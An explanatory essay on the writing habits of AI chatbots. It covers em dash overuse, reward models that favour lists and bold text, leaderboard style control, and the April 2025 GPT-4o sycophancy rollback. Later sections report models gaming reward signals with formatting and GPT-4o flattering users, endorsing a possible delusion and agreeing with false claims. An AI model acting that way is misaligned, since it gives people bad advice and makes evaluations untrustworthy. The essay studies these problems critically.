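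In a second experiment, Freeburg added "Do not use em dashes" to the markdown ban for four of the models. GPT-4.1 used 11.51 em dashes per 1,000 words with no restrictions, 8.20 with the markdown ban and 3.86 with both bans, which was still a higher rate than in the average human essay. With both bans, DeepSeek V3 used 1.57, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 used none. The results for the two OpenAI models fit Altman's announcement, since only the newer one avoided em dashes entirely, although Freeburg put the ban in the prompt and not in custom instructions.

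GPT-4.1 did worse in long essays. When Freeburg asked for 5,000 words on each of three topics, it used 14.03 em dashes per 1,000 words without restrictions and 6.97 under the explicit ban. Freeburg suggests that longer texts need more transitions, but the rate per 1,000 words already adjusts for length.

GPT-5.4 also used few em dashes without being asked to avoid them. It used 1.43 per 1,000 words, less than a seventh of GPT-4.1's rate, and only 0.75 in the second experiment. The default rate had therefore fallen by early 2026, which the November announcement hadn't promised. Freeburg infers that OpenAI reduced it deliberately. The tests include no OpenAI model released between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, so they can't show when the rate fell or whether it fell gradually.

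### Markdown, old books or raters

Models learn em dashes from human text, but this doesn't explain why some use so many more than people do. StatsChat (2025), a statistics blog, summarizes an analysis in which Maria Sukhareva says that the dashes come from the training data and that models use too many of them.

Freeburg explains the em dash as what remains of markdown when a model writes plain prose. Much of models' training text, such as software documentation on GitHub and answers on Stack Exchange, uses markdown, where a hyphen can start a list item and a row of hyphens can separate two sections. Freeburg argues that models learn from this to separate two ideas with some kind of dash. If an instruction rules out headings and lists, the em dash is still available because it is also ordinary punctuation. Preference training can then strengthen or weaken the habit.

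The argument is weakest where it moves from hyphens to em dashes. Freeburg acknowledges that the em dash has no function in markdown, and nobody has shown that learning to start lists with hyphens makes a model more likely to interrupt sentences with em dashes. In *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, Sean Goedecke makes a similar objection to theories in which software turned hyphens into em dashes in the training data. He argues that such errors would teach a model to put em dashes where hyphens belong, not to use them like parentheses.

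Freeburg's own markdown counts give the theory limited support. Across the twelve models, the rates of em dashes and markdown features under the plain prompt have a correlation of about 0.57. But Claude Opus 4.6 used hardly any markdown and had the second-highest rate of em dashes, and GPT-4o mini used almost as much markdown as GPT-4.1 but fewer than half as many em dashes. The sample is also small, and several of the models come from the same company and probably share training data and methods.

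The theory is also hard to test, as Freeburg concedes, because it can explain a high rate of dashes by later training that amplified the habit and a low rate by later training that suppressed it. Freeburg treats GPT-4.1's dashes under the prose-only prompt as evidence that they survive a ban on formatting. When Claude's dashes almost disappeared under the same prompt, Freeburg attributed this to Anthropic's training. Yet the Claude result arguably links dashes and formatting more closely, because they disappeared together.

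The comparison with a base model is also inconclusive. Freeburg had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B write on the same ten topics. The base version produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000, and the tuned version produced none in 9,241. Later training removed Llama's dashes, but the theory can explain GPT-4.1 only if later training increases them. Freeburg takes the base model's four dashes as evidence of a latent tendency, but any model that learns from human text will produce some. The base model's rate was well below the human average of 3.23 per 1,000 words, so there was no overuse for later training to amplify. Its 28 markdown features are better evidence of a habit from the training data, though they reveal little about dashes.

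*The Last Fingerprint* is by one independent researcher, Freeburg, and its counts are more useful than its explanation. Freeburg lists two future tests: comparing base and tuned models in a family where training adds em dashes, and counting the dashes in the training data.

Goedecke attributes the overuse of em dashes to older printed books in the training data. He reports that GPT-3.5 didn't overuse them, that GPT-4o used about ten times as many, and that GPT-4.1 was worse still. He argues that between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, AI companies ran short of good training text and began scanning printed books. Court filings show that Anthropic started in February 2024. Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar and that the scanned books were older, on average, than the pirated ones used before. He cites a study of punctuation in which dashes peaked at about 0.35% of the word count around 1860,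 compared with 0.25% to 0.275% in recent decades.

Those percentages are too close together to explain the habit. They amount to 3.5 dashes per 1,000 words in 1860 and about 2.6 more recently, while GPT-4.1 used 10.62 in Freeburg's test. A model that copied the average punctuation of 1860 would use dashes at only about a third of GPT-4.1's rate. Some famous novels come closer to that rate, which is about one dash every 94 words. 99% Invisible counts one every 129 words in *Moby-Dick* and one every 90 in *Jane Eyre*. But the model would have had to learn its punctuation from the most dash-heavy novels while learning little else from them. Goedecke wonders why, if he is right, AI prose doesn't read more like *Moby-Dick*.

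The dates are also a problem, because GPT-4o came out only three months after Anthropic began scanning, so OpenAI would probably have had to start earlier. Goedecke says he may be wrong about the dates and that his account is largely speculation.

He also rejects several other explanations. One is that models use em dashes because almost anything can follow one. He replies that other punctuation marks are just as flexible, and that GPT-3.5 generated text in the same way without overusing em dashes. Another is that em dashes save space, but a comma is just as short and could often replace one. He checked whether the dialect of the people who rate answers could be responsible, as some suspected with "delve". In a collection of Nigerian English, em dashes were only 0.022% of the word count, less than a tenth of the general rate.

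The remaining explanation is that people preferred answers with em dashes. Freeburg suggests that raters may think the mark makes prose look polished, while Goedecke suggests that they may find it more conversational. The most direct evidence is a 2025 interview, transcribed by 99% Invisible, in which Altman said that OpenAI added em dashes because users liked them. Freeburg also reports that Altman admitted adjusting the frequency to suit users, but cites a 2024 post on X.

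Altman could know what OpenAI did, whereas Freeburg and Goedecke had to infer causes from outputs and dates. 99% Invisible doubts that his account is complete. Altman mentioned users but not paid raters, reward models or example answers. His account also covers only OpenAI, while Anthropic's and DeepSeek's models used em dashes heavily too.

Freeburg objects that a preference for polished prose can't explain why em dashes persist when formatting is banned but semicolons, another mark of careful writing, do not. But the study counted only em dashes and markdown features, so it provides no evidence about semicolons. A ban on headings and lists also does not apply to either mark.

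Rater preference and training data could both have contributed. Preference training mostly amplifies existing habits, so models probably picked up the dashes from their training data first. Newer models also learn from text that older models wrote, as Goedecke points out, which could keep the habit going. Goedecke doesn't know how anyone could prove or disprove that raters liked em dashes, but an experiment like the ones on "delve" would be a good start. Researchers could show people two copies of a text, one with em dashes and one with commas or parentheses in their place. This would be easier to control than the "delve" experiments because the words would stay the same.

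### Medical papers and congressional press releases

Em dashes have also become more common in writing that people publish under their own names. The newsletter The Medium is the Message (2026) informally counted em dashes in 1,276 Substack essays and found a 5.7-fold rise between 2021 and early 2026.

Larger studies of em dashes need a source that preserves them. PubMed, the database that researchers used to track "delve", replaces or removes most typographic punctuation. *em—ergence of the em—dash* (Czuma, 2026) instead used medRxiv, a website where health researchers post papers before peer review, whose files keep em dashes intact. Lost punctuation may also affect Goedecke's check of Nigerian English, since a low count could mean that the collection had lost its em dashes.

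Czuma registered a plan before running the main analysis, which covered the discussion sections of 69,632 papers from 2020 to 2025. These sections contain more continuous argument than the rest of a paper. The share of discussion sections with at least one em dash rose from 4.23% before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to 11.58% afterwards. It was still 4.42% in 2023, then rose to 8.03% in 2024 and 20.30% in 2025.

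The plan included two placebo tests, which look for a rise where language models shouldn't have caused one. The first used only papers from before ChatGPT and compared those posted up to June 2021 with later ones. The share changed by 0.13 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, so em dashes weren't already spreading. The second looked at passages that authors have little reason to polish with a chatbot. In statements about data availability, em dashes were almost absent both before and after. In acknowledgments they went from 0.22% to 0.46%. Czuma treats this tiny absolute change as essentially no effect, but the share did double. A change in how medRxiv converts files might therefore explain some of the rise, but it is unlikely to be the main cause, because em dashes stayed rare in data statements and increased more in discussions than in results sections.

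Other signs point to language models. The share of abstracts with at least one of eight words that models favor, including "delve" and "underscore", rose from 1.97% to 7.52%. In 2025, 32.1% of papers that declared AI use had an em dash in the discussion, compared with 19.9% of other papers. Czuma added this comparison after seeing the main results, and the software that identified the declarations made a fair number of mistakes.

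The second study, *the em—dash em—beds in Congress* (Czuma, 2026), examined 146,239 press releases from 480 offices of members of the US Congress. It mainly counted em dashes without spaces around them, because American press style puts a space on each side, which makes spaced dashes normal in press releases. Unspaced dashes averaged between 0.10 and 0.12 per 1,000 characters each year from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 0.217 in 2025. The table compares the yearly shares in the two studies.

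| Year | medRxiv discussions with an em dash | Congressional releases with an unspaced em dash |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.00% | not studied |
| 2021 | 4.61% | 12.9% |
| 2022 | 4.00% | 12.9% |
| 2023 | 4.42% | 13.4% |
| 2024 | 8.03% | 14.7% |
| 2025 | 20.30% | 24.8% |

Among 262 offices with enough releases before and after ChatGPT, 75.6% increased their use of em dashes. Hyphen use stayed about the same, so software wasn't simply converting hyphens into em dashes. Em dash use did not rise at any of three placebo dates before ChatGPT's release.

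The congressional result is still weaker than the medical one. Press releases usually open with a place name and an em dash, which Czuma had to remove before counting. The registered plan allowed these dashes to remain near the start of at most 2% of releases, but they remained in about 5%. They probably didn't cause the rise, since most had spaces around them and they were more common in 2021 than in 2025. Czuma nevertheless calls the interpretation exploratory because the study missed the 2% limit. The main comparison also only just passed, with em dash use after ChatGPT at 1.55 times the earlier level and a threshold of 1.5. A simple average of the yearly figures gives 1.43.

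A new Congress and a new administration also took office in January 2025, so new staff may have introduced a different style. The rise was about the same for Democrats and Republicans, and it also appeared in offices that were present every year. This makes a simple political explanation less likely, but an office can hire new writers while its member stays the same.

Czuma suggests that the rise came so long after ChatGPT's release because professionals adopted the tool slowly and waited for better models. Another possible reason is that GPT-3.5 seldom wrote em dashes, as Goedecke reports. Many researchers must have been using ChatGPT by early 2024, because "delve" had already peaked in arXiv abstracts by then. If Goedecke is right, GPT-3.5 would have added "delve" to their papers but few em dashes. Em dashes became more common in medical papers in 2024, the year GPT-4o appeared. The jump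 in Congress fits this explanation less well, because GPT-4o had been available for more than half a year by then.

In the first four months of 2026, the medRxiv share was 20.89%, almost the same as in 2025. The rise may have stopped because newer models used fewer em dashes, because authors had begun to delete them, or because most authors who wanted to use a chatbot already did.

### Writers accused of using AI

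Bryan Vance, a journalist in Portland, Oregon, visits grocery stores and lists the best prices in a newsletter that he writes himself. A Reddit user accused him of using ChatGPT and cited his "extra long em dashes that are not possible to replicate on a normal keyboard". Most keyboards have no em dash key, but shortcuts and autocorrect can produce the mark. Vance told 99% Invisible that he uses it to separate a product from its price.

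The figures from Czuma's two studies show how often such an accusation could be wrong. Em dashes appeared in 4.23% of medRxiv discussions before ChatGPT and in 20.30% in 2025. If the writers who already used em dashes kept doing so, about a fifth of the 2025 discussions with an em dash would have had one anyway. The same calculation gives about half for the congressional releases. The rest would not all be machine-written either, because some authors use a model only to translate or edit their own text.

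Wikipedia editors list the em dash in their guide to signs of AI writing, but they add that people use it too and that "no one is taking your em-dashes away". FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) quotes their warning that signs involving punctuation may not apply outside Wikipedia. The absence of em dashes is also weak evidence that a person wrote a text, because Claude Opus 4.6 almost stopped using them when Freeburg asked for plain prose, and ChatGPT users have been able to ban them in their settings since November 2025.

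Some writers have given up the mark to avoid suspicion, according to Goedecke. Others have defended it. Cocogun, an advertising agency in Sydney, designed a curved replacement called the "am dash" that people could use to show they had written a text themselves, and thousands downloaded the fonts. *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint If You Didn't Already* (2026) argues that readers should compare a text with what the same person wrote before ChatGPT. Its author learned to use the mark from William Zinsser's guide *On Writing Well* and keeps hearing that the dashes make good posts look machine-written. The comparison would protect people whose published work shows a long-standing habit, but it wouldn't help a student who has just started using em dashes.

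## Lists, headings and bold text

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to repair an old bicycle or buy a new one may get an answer with three bold headings, "Cost", "Safety" and "Convenience", and three bullet points under each. All nine points may be true, but the answer doesn't explain how they relate to each other. One sentence might help more, such as "Repair it unless the frame is cracked, because everything else is cheap to replace."

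Models produce lists, headings and bold text with markdown. This formatting is easier to spot than em dashes, but its overuse is harder to correct because the formatting is often more useful. Banning lists outright would also spoil the answers that need them.

### When a list helps

Lists work well for content with separate parts. Numbered steps help someone resetting a router find their place again after looking at the device. A table is better than a paragraph for comparing the weights and prices of six tents. In a long answer, headings let readers skip to the part they need. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the standing instructions for one of the company's recent models, allows lists when the content has enough parts for a list to make it clearer. It also tells Claude to balance a dense, complete answer against the reader's need to scan it quickly.

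Lists work less well for arguments. In a paragraph, words such as "because" and "unless" connect claims, and readers tend to notice when a connection is missing. Bullet points don't need these words, so a model can put "lower upfront cost" above "may need further repairs" without working out which matters more, and the tidy layout makes the answer look complete. If a list replaces a judgement that the reader needed, the habit is more than a quirk because it changes what the answer tells the reader.

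### What preference data rewards

Freeburg found markdown even in a base model's essays, so the habit of using it starts before preference training. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues showed in *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) how preference training can strengthen it.

They first compared winning and losing answers in four collections of preference data. One contained about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. The winning answers averaged 192 words, compared with 160 for the losing ones, and had more lists and bold text. GPT-4, which had judged the answers in two of the other collections, usually favoured these features more strongly than people did. Unlike people, it also favoured emojis and links.

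These counts can't separate the effect of layout from that of content, because an answer with a list may also be the better answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore took answers that contained a feature and paired each with a copy that had only that feature removed. They gave 200 pairs per feature to seven models that judge answers, most of them reward models. A judge with no preference would choose the formatted version half the time. The table shows how often each judge did, with ties counting as half.

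| Judge | Bold text | List |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97% | 93.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% |
| OffsetBias-RM | 77.5% | 84% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50% |

Even a tiny bonus for bold text would produce a figure near 100%, because the two versions have the same content. A bonus that small might never outweigh a factual mistake. Zhang and colleagues give examples in which bold text led GPT-4 to choose an answer with worse content, but they don't report how often this happened. They also didn't show the altered pairs to people, so their evidence about human taste comes only from the first comparison.

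OffsetBias-RM is a version of FsfairX that other researchers retrained to remove several biases, though not format bias. The retraining reduced its preference for bold text but increased its preference for lists from 68.5% to 84%.

### A few hundred biased examples

Zhang and colleagues then tested how much biased data it takes to create a preference. They started with UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers scored by GPT-4, and deleted all the examples that contained the feature under study. A reward model trained on the rest chose the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected answer was the same text without the list.

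The reward model chose lists 71.5% of the time when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and 77.5% of the time when they made up 0.7%. When biased pairs for bold text made up 0.7% of the data, the model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88%. The original collection had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500.

The cleaned data made this easier because it contained no lists and therefore nothing to counteract the new examples. Ordinary preference data has lists in both winning and losing answers, so a few hundred biased pairs would probably have less effect there. But developers can't easily check every pair in a large collection, and a slight but consistent preference among raters could supply far more than 500 biased examples.

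Zhang and colleagues then used their reward models to train language models. An instruction-tuned Llama 3 wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, and the researchers used direct preference optimisation to train it on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Llama already often used lists and bold text, and training increased both, even with the reward model trained on cleaned data.

The increase was larger when the model kept writing new answers during training. In another experiment, the researchers started with a version of Llama 3 that used less formatting. One round of training on 20,000 prompts led to about as much formatting as a single pass over 60,000. Further rounds, with new answers from the updated model, led to much more. Repeating the cycle of writing and scoring therefore seems to matter more than the amount of data. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model can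 raise its score more easily by adding a list than by improving the content.

### Removing the preference from reward models

Zhang and colleagues removed every training pair in which an answer contained bold text or a list, which eliminated 57% of their data. The resulting reward model had almost no preference for either feature, but it was worse at judging content. On the harder chat questions in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, it picked the better answer 64.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the model trained on all the data.

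They had more success with a reward model that gives every answer two scores, q for quality and f for format. Training fits the sum of the two to the raters' choices and adds a penalty:

penalty = |corr(q, n)| − corr(f, n)

Here n is the number of bold words or list items in an answer, and corr is the correlation across a batch of answers. The penalty is lowest when the quality score is unrelated to n and the format score follows n closely. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes ODIN, the earlier method that inspired this one. ODIN separates quality from length in the same way, then discards the length score before training the language model.

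Fewer than 2% of the answers contained bold text, so many batches had none and the correlation became unstable. Zhang and colleagues grouped the pairs by whether they contained the feature and skipped the penalty for batches without it. Their final reward model chose bold text 50.5% of the time, down from 89% without the correction, and lists 53% of the time, down from 92.5%. It got 72.8% of the harder chat questions right.

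The corrected model may have undervalued useful lists, but that test couldn't detect this because Zhang and colleagues had removed the questions on which only one answer had bold text or a list.

Research on answer length suggests this is a real risk. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments by Bu and colleagues with balanced data and with two-score models. Both methods weakened the link between length and reward but also lowered overall accuracy. On prompts where raters wanted the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some of the best reward models now overcorrect and penalize long answers. It tests this with mathematics questions, because a model can expand a correct solution to several hundred words without making it wrong. Under the paper's standard, reward models may still consider length, but extra words should not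 make a wrong answer beat a right one.

Other papers try to make the correction more precise. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that many earlier methods assume a straight-line relationship between length and reward. It fits a curve instead, which can account for a bonus that grows quickly and then levels off. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects the reward model as it scores answers, so the developer doesn't have to retrain it. The method covers length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text, all of which a program can count.

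*BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on Chatbot Arena votes in which the voter preferred the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much markdown. A reward model that relies on length and layout will get these comparisons wrong. The test doesn't assume that shorter answers are better, since a person preferred each of them.

*Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting one preference can strengthen another. If a reward model favours confident or flattering answers as well as long ones, a language model that is no longer rewarded for length may become more confident or flattering instead. The paper's review of earlier research identifies sycophancy and expressed confidence as the most likely substitutes for length. A developer who removes an annoying layout could end up with a more harmful bias.

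The problem doesn't depend on human raters. The same paper cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which models were trained to satisfy checklists of what an answer should and shouldn't contain. Items the answer should include carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers satisfied more of them. The models' answers grew longer, though no rater had expressed a preference for length.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

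Format preferences also affect public rankings. Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena, ranks models by people's votes, using the Bradley-Terry formula that developers use for reward models. In August 2024, its operators tried to separate the effect of style from that of content. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, which adds style to the formula:

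P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models. The four z values measure how much A's answer exceeds B's in length, lists, headings and bold text, and the g values are the weights voters seem to give these differences. LMSYS divides each difference by the two answers' total, so 20 extra tokens (the units of text that models process) count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then puts all four features on a common scale.

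Suppose that a model with long, heavily formatted answers beats a plainer one in 55% of votes, and that its answers score one unit higher on all four style scales. Without style control, the formula gives it a lead of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. LMSYS estimated weights of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text, which add up to 0.323. Style therefore accounts for more than the whole lead, and without it the model's strength is about 0.12 below its rival's. The formula predicts that the model would win only 47% of votes if both wrote in the same style, so style control moves it below the plainer model in the ranking.

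Votes on these two models alone couldn't reveal this, because a constant difference in style would look the same as a difference in quality. LMSYS estimates the weights from votes on many models whose answers vary in style.

The table shows how some real rankings changed.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Markdown controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
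| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Length influenced voters more than markdown did. When LMSYS controlled only for markdown, lists had a weight of 0.111. When it also controlled for length, that weight fell to 0.031, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later LMArena analysis that also controls for emotional tone, found similar weights of 0.238 for length and between 0.014 and 0.029 for each kind of markdown. Voters therefore only slightly prefer lists and bold text when length is held constant, though preference training can amplify even a slight preference.

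Style control has its own bias if longer answers are often better. LMSYS notes that on a reasoning question, an answer that explains each step is both longer and more useful. Style control would attribute part of that usefulness to length and underrate the model. LMSYS calls its analysis observational and hopes to run randomized trials to measure how length and markdown themselves affect votes. Other leaderboards have made similar adjustments. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) controls for length, markdown and how long an answer took to load.

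### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025, people questioned a high-ranking version of Meta's Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard. Meta had entered "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which differed from the public Maverick model. In a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, promised to add the public version and changed its rules for developers.

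The statement didn't mention formatting, but critics did. Surge AI, which sells training data and so has a commercial interest in the argument, described the experimental model's answer to "what time is it?" as a set of bulleted options with bold text and emojis. LMArena's own analysis fits the complaint, since the experimental version and xAI's Grok-3 both fell in the ranking when the formula controlled for style and sentiment.

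A single answer from a critic can't show how typical this style was, but it suggests how a developer might come to reward a tic that its users dislike. Someone comparing two answers once may choose the more elaborate one, even though a person who reads such answers all day may find them tiresome.

### Anthropic's rules for lists

Anthropic publishes most of the system prompts for its Claude apps, so outsiders can track changes to its rules. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, suggests reading a system prompt as a record of what the model used to do before Anthropic told it to stop. On that reading, lists have been a persistent problem. The software company PromptLayer, in *What we can learn from Anthropic's system prompt updates*, dates a rule against unrequested lists to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024. jsynowiec, in *Evolution of Claude system prompts*,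 counts list formatting among the few subjects on which Anthropic kept its rules through Claude Opus 4.7.

The rules were strictest in late 2025. Anthropic's *System prompts* shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were told to write reports, explanations and technical documentation without bullets, numbered lists or "excessive bolded text anywhere". In casual or emotional conversations, they were to use lists only on request. Any bullet point had to be at least a sentence or two long, unless the user wanted otherwise.

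Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, had a similar rule for reports and explanations but allowed lists elsewhere when complex content would be unclear without them. For Fable 5.1, in September, Anthropic removed the ban on lists in reports. It still told the model to use as little formatting as clarity required, to obey users who asked for none, and to avoid bullet points when declining a request. It also explained that the model should leave formatting out of friendly or personal chats because formatting makes a conversation feel more formal.

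Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, argues that the earlier rule had backfired. Breunig complains that Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", packing short points into dense paragraphs. If so, the models still listed points without connecting them, and removing the bullets only made the points harder to scan.

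Breunig blames the system prompt only in part, and the published prompts support that caution. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows that Opus 5's published instructions never included the strict rule against lists. From the model's release in July, they allowed lists on request or when the content was complex enough for lists to help. The strict rule therefore can't directly explain Opus 5's style, although the same prompt's demand for brief, focused answers might have contributed. Training is another possible cause. The published instructions are also incomplete. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) discovered this when Fable 5.1 described rules for ending conversations that weren't in them.

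These prompts apply only to Claude's apps. Companies that build products on Anthropic's API get the model without them, so any change they see in its default formatting most likely comes from training.

### Instructions in long conversations

Users can also ask for plain paragraphs. This instruction removed nearly all the markdown in Freeburg's test, but each essay was a separate request, so the test can't show whether the instruction would still work after fifty messages.

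An instruction to avoid lists may weaken as a conversation grows, because it becomes a smaller part of the text that the model reads before each answer. If the model writes a list anyway, that list becomes part of the text too and may make another more likely.

Anthropic has treated forgotten instructions as a general problem. In its prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, it warned that "Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations" and explained that it might add reminders to the end of a user's message. The Opus 5 prompt describes the same kind of reminder. None of these prompts gives figures or mentions lists when discussing forgotten instructions, so they don't show how quickly Claude would forget a ban on bullet points. In the apps, a user who sees bullets return can repeat the request or save it as a standing preference.

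## Flattering openers and the GPT-4o rollback

Chatbots often begin an answer by complimenting the user. Common openers are "Great question!" and "You're absolutely right!", the latter when a user objects or corrects the chatbot. These phrases are as easy to count as em dashes, but they also make claims that can be false.

Agreeing with a user changes the content of an answer, even without praise, whereas praise may change only the tone. For example, "Yes, daily watering will help your cactus grow" contains no flattery, but following this advice will kill the cactus.

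A language model may say "You're absolutely right!" whether the user is right or wrong. Suppose a programmer tells a coding assistant that a list can never be empty and asks it to delete the check for empty lists. If the programmer is right, the phrase is true and merely effusive. If the list can be empty, an assistant that agrees and deletes the check introduces a bug, with or without the phrase.

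A test for a bias towards agreement has to keep the question the same and change only what the user seems to believe:

agreement bias = P(model endorses a claim | user asserts it) − P(model endorses it | user gives no opinion)

If a model endorsed a set of false claims 10% of the time when asked neutrally and 35% of the time when the user asserted them, its bias would be 25 percentage points, whether it wrote politely or bluntly.

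### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentioned better problem-solving and "subtle changes to the way it responds" that would make the model more proactive.

Users spent the weekend posting examples of less subtle flattery. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025), a Fortune report, describes a screenshot in which a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". GPT-4o called this "incredibly powerful" and encouraged the user. The writer Tim Urban asked it for feedback on some chapters of his manuscript and joked that he now felt like Mark Twain. The praise Urban received was useless as editing, but the first answer was worse because it endorsed what may have been a delusion.

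OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explained that the company had tried to improve the model's default personality and had relied too much on short-term feedback. The resulting answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Willison found this account "relatively thin" and much preferred the second, which he compared to the report engineers write after an outage.

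That second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), appeared on 2 May. It describes a wider problem than flattery, in which the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI therefore regarded the episode as a change in what the model told people as well as in its tone.

OpenAI says it builds an update by testing many small adjustments to training independently, combining the promising ones in a single model and evaluating that model before launch. The candidates for the April update included changes to how it used user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

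OpenAI hasn't published its real weights or scores, but an example with invented numbers shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose the total reward for a candid answer is 0.30 higher than for a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces this lead by 0.12. Any one change leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.18, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.06. In the formula for preference training, with a penalty weight β of 0.05, the original reward would multiply the odds of the candid answer over the flattering one by exp(0.30/0.05), or about 400. The combined reward would instead multiply the odds of the flattering answer over the candid one by exp(0.06/0.05), or about 3.3.

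Thumbs-up data also differs from paid raters' comparisons. Raters usually judge answers to somebody else's question, while a ChatGPT user may be judging an answer that has just praised their own work, often with no more candid answer beside it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* warns that sycophantic models may exploit quirks in human evaluators to look preferable without giving better answers. This concern extends to users when their clicks are used as a reward, since they are then the evaluators.

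OpenAI still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It called its explanation an early assessment, and the account includes no comparison with a model trained without the new signal. The thumbs-up data therefore plausibly contributed, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much. The evidence on memory is even weaker, because OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

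### Good test results and a few uneasy testers

OpenAI had tested the update before launch, and most of the results were good. Its automated evaluations generally showed no problems. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model, and OpenAI compared their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those for the existing model. The users seemed to like the new model.

The A/B test used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a measure of success, and OpenAI had used the same kind of ratings as a reward when training the update. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, both training and testing would favour those answers. OpenAI's account doesn't spell out this weakness.

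OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, an exercise it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against the favourable numbers and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI had already decided that sycophancy was a defect, but no evaluation in its launch process tracked it, so none could stop a launch because of it. The company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Nolan quotes the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, which states that the assistant exists to help users and shouldn't "flatter them or agree with them all the time".

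OpenAI had relied on similar evidence in August 2024, when it released a GPT-4o update that users tended to prefer, according to its experiments and feedback. It admitted in the release notes that it couldn't say exactly how the answers differed, because measuring such changes was still a research problem. Relying on unexplained preferences is risky for a model that gives advice, since users may prefer the new answers for qualities that make the advice worse.

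### Five days from launch to withdrawal

The rollout began on a Thursday and ended the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday, Altman posted that all free users had the old version back and that paying users should get it later that day.

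OpenAI could act this quickly because it had an earlier model to go back to. The prompt change was a stopgap, and the rollback replaced the weights without retraining. When a habit has built up over several versions, a developer can only roll it back by giving up everything else those versions improved.

The rollback may not have removed all the flattery. Altman had complained that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model too sycophantic and annoying, but OpenAI reversed only the latest one. It described the restored version's answers as "more balanced" rather than free of flattery.

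OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour or personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early test phase for users who wanted to give feedback, and a choice of personalities. Choosing a personality is a reasonable solution when users disagree about tone, but a poor one when the model gives bad advice, because the users who most enjoy agreement may also be the ones who most need to hear objections.

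### One compliment and a hundred

Users complained about answers that test users had apparently liked. Nolan reports a possible explanation from the journalist Kelsey Piper, who compared the episode to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that did well in taste tests but then angered Coca-Cola drinkers. Piper guessed that flattering answers "probably win a side-by-side" but that users hate constant flattery.

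A single comparison can't detect this kind of fatigue, just as it can't with elaborate formatting. This explanation fits OpenAI's first account, in which the company blamed short-term feedback and its failure to consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

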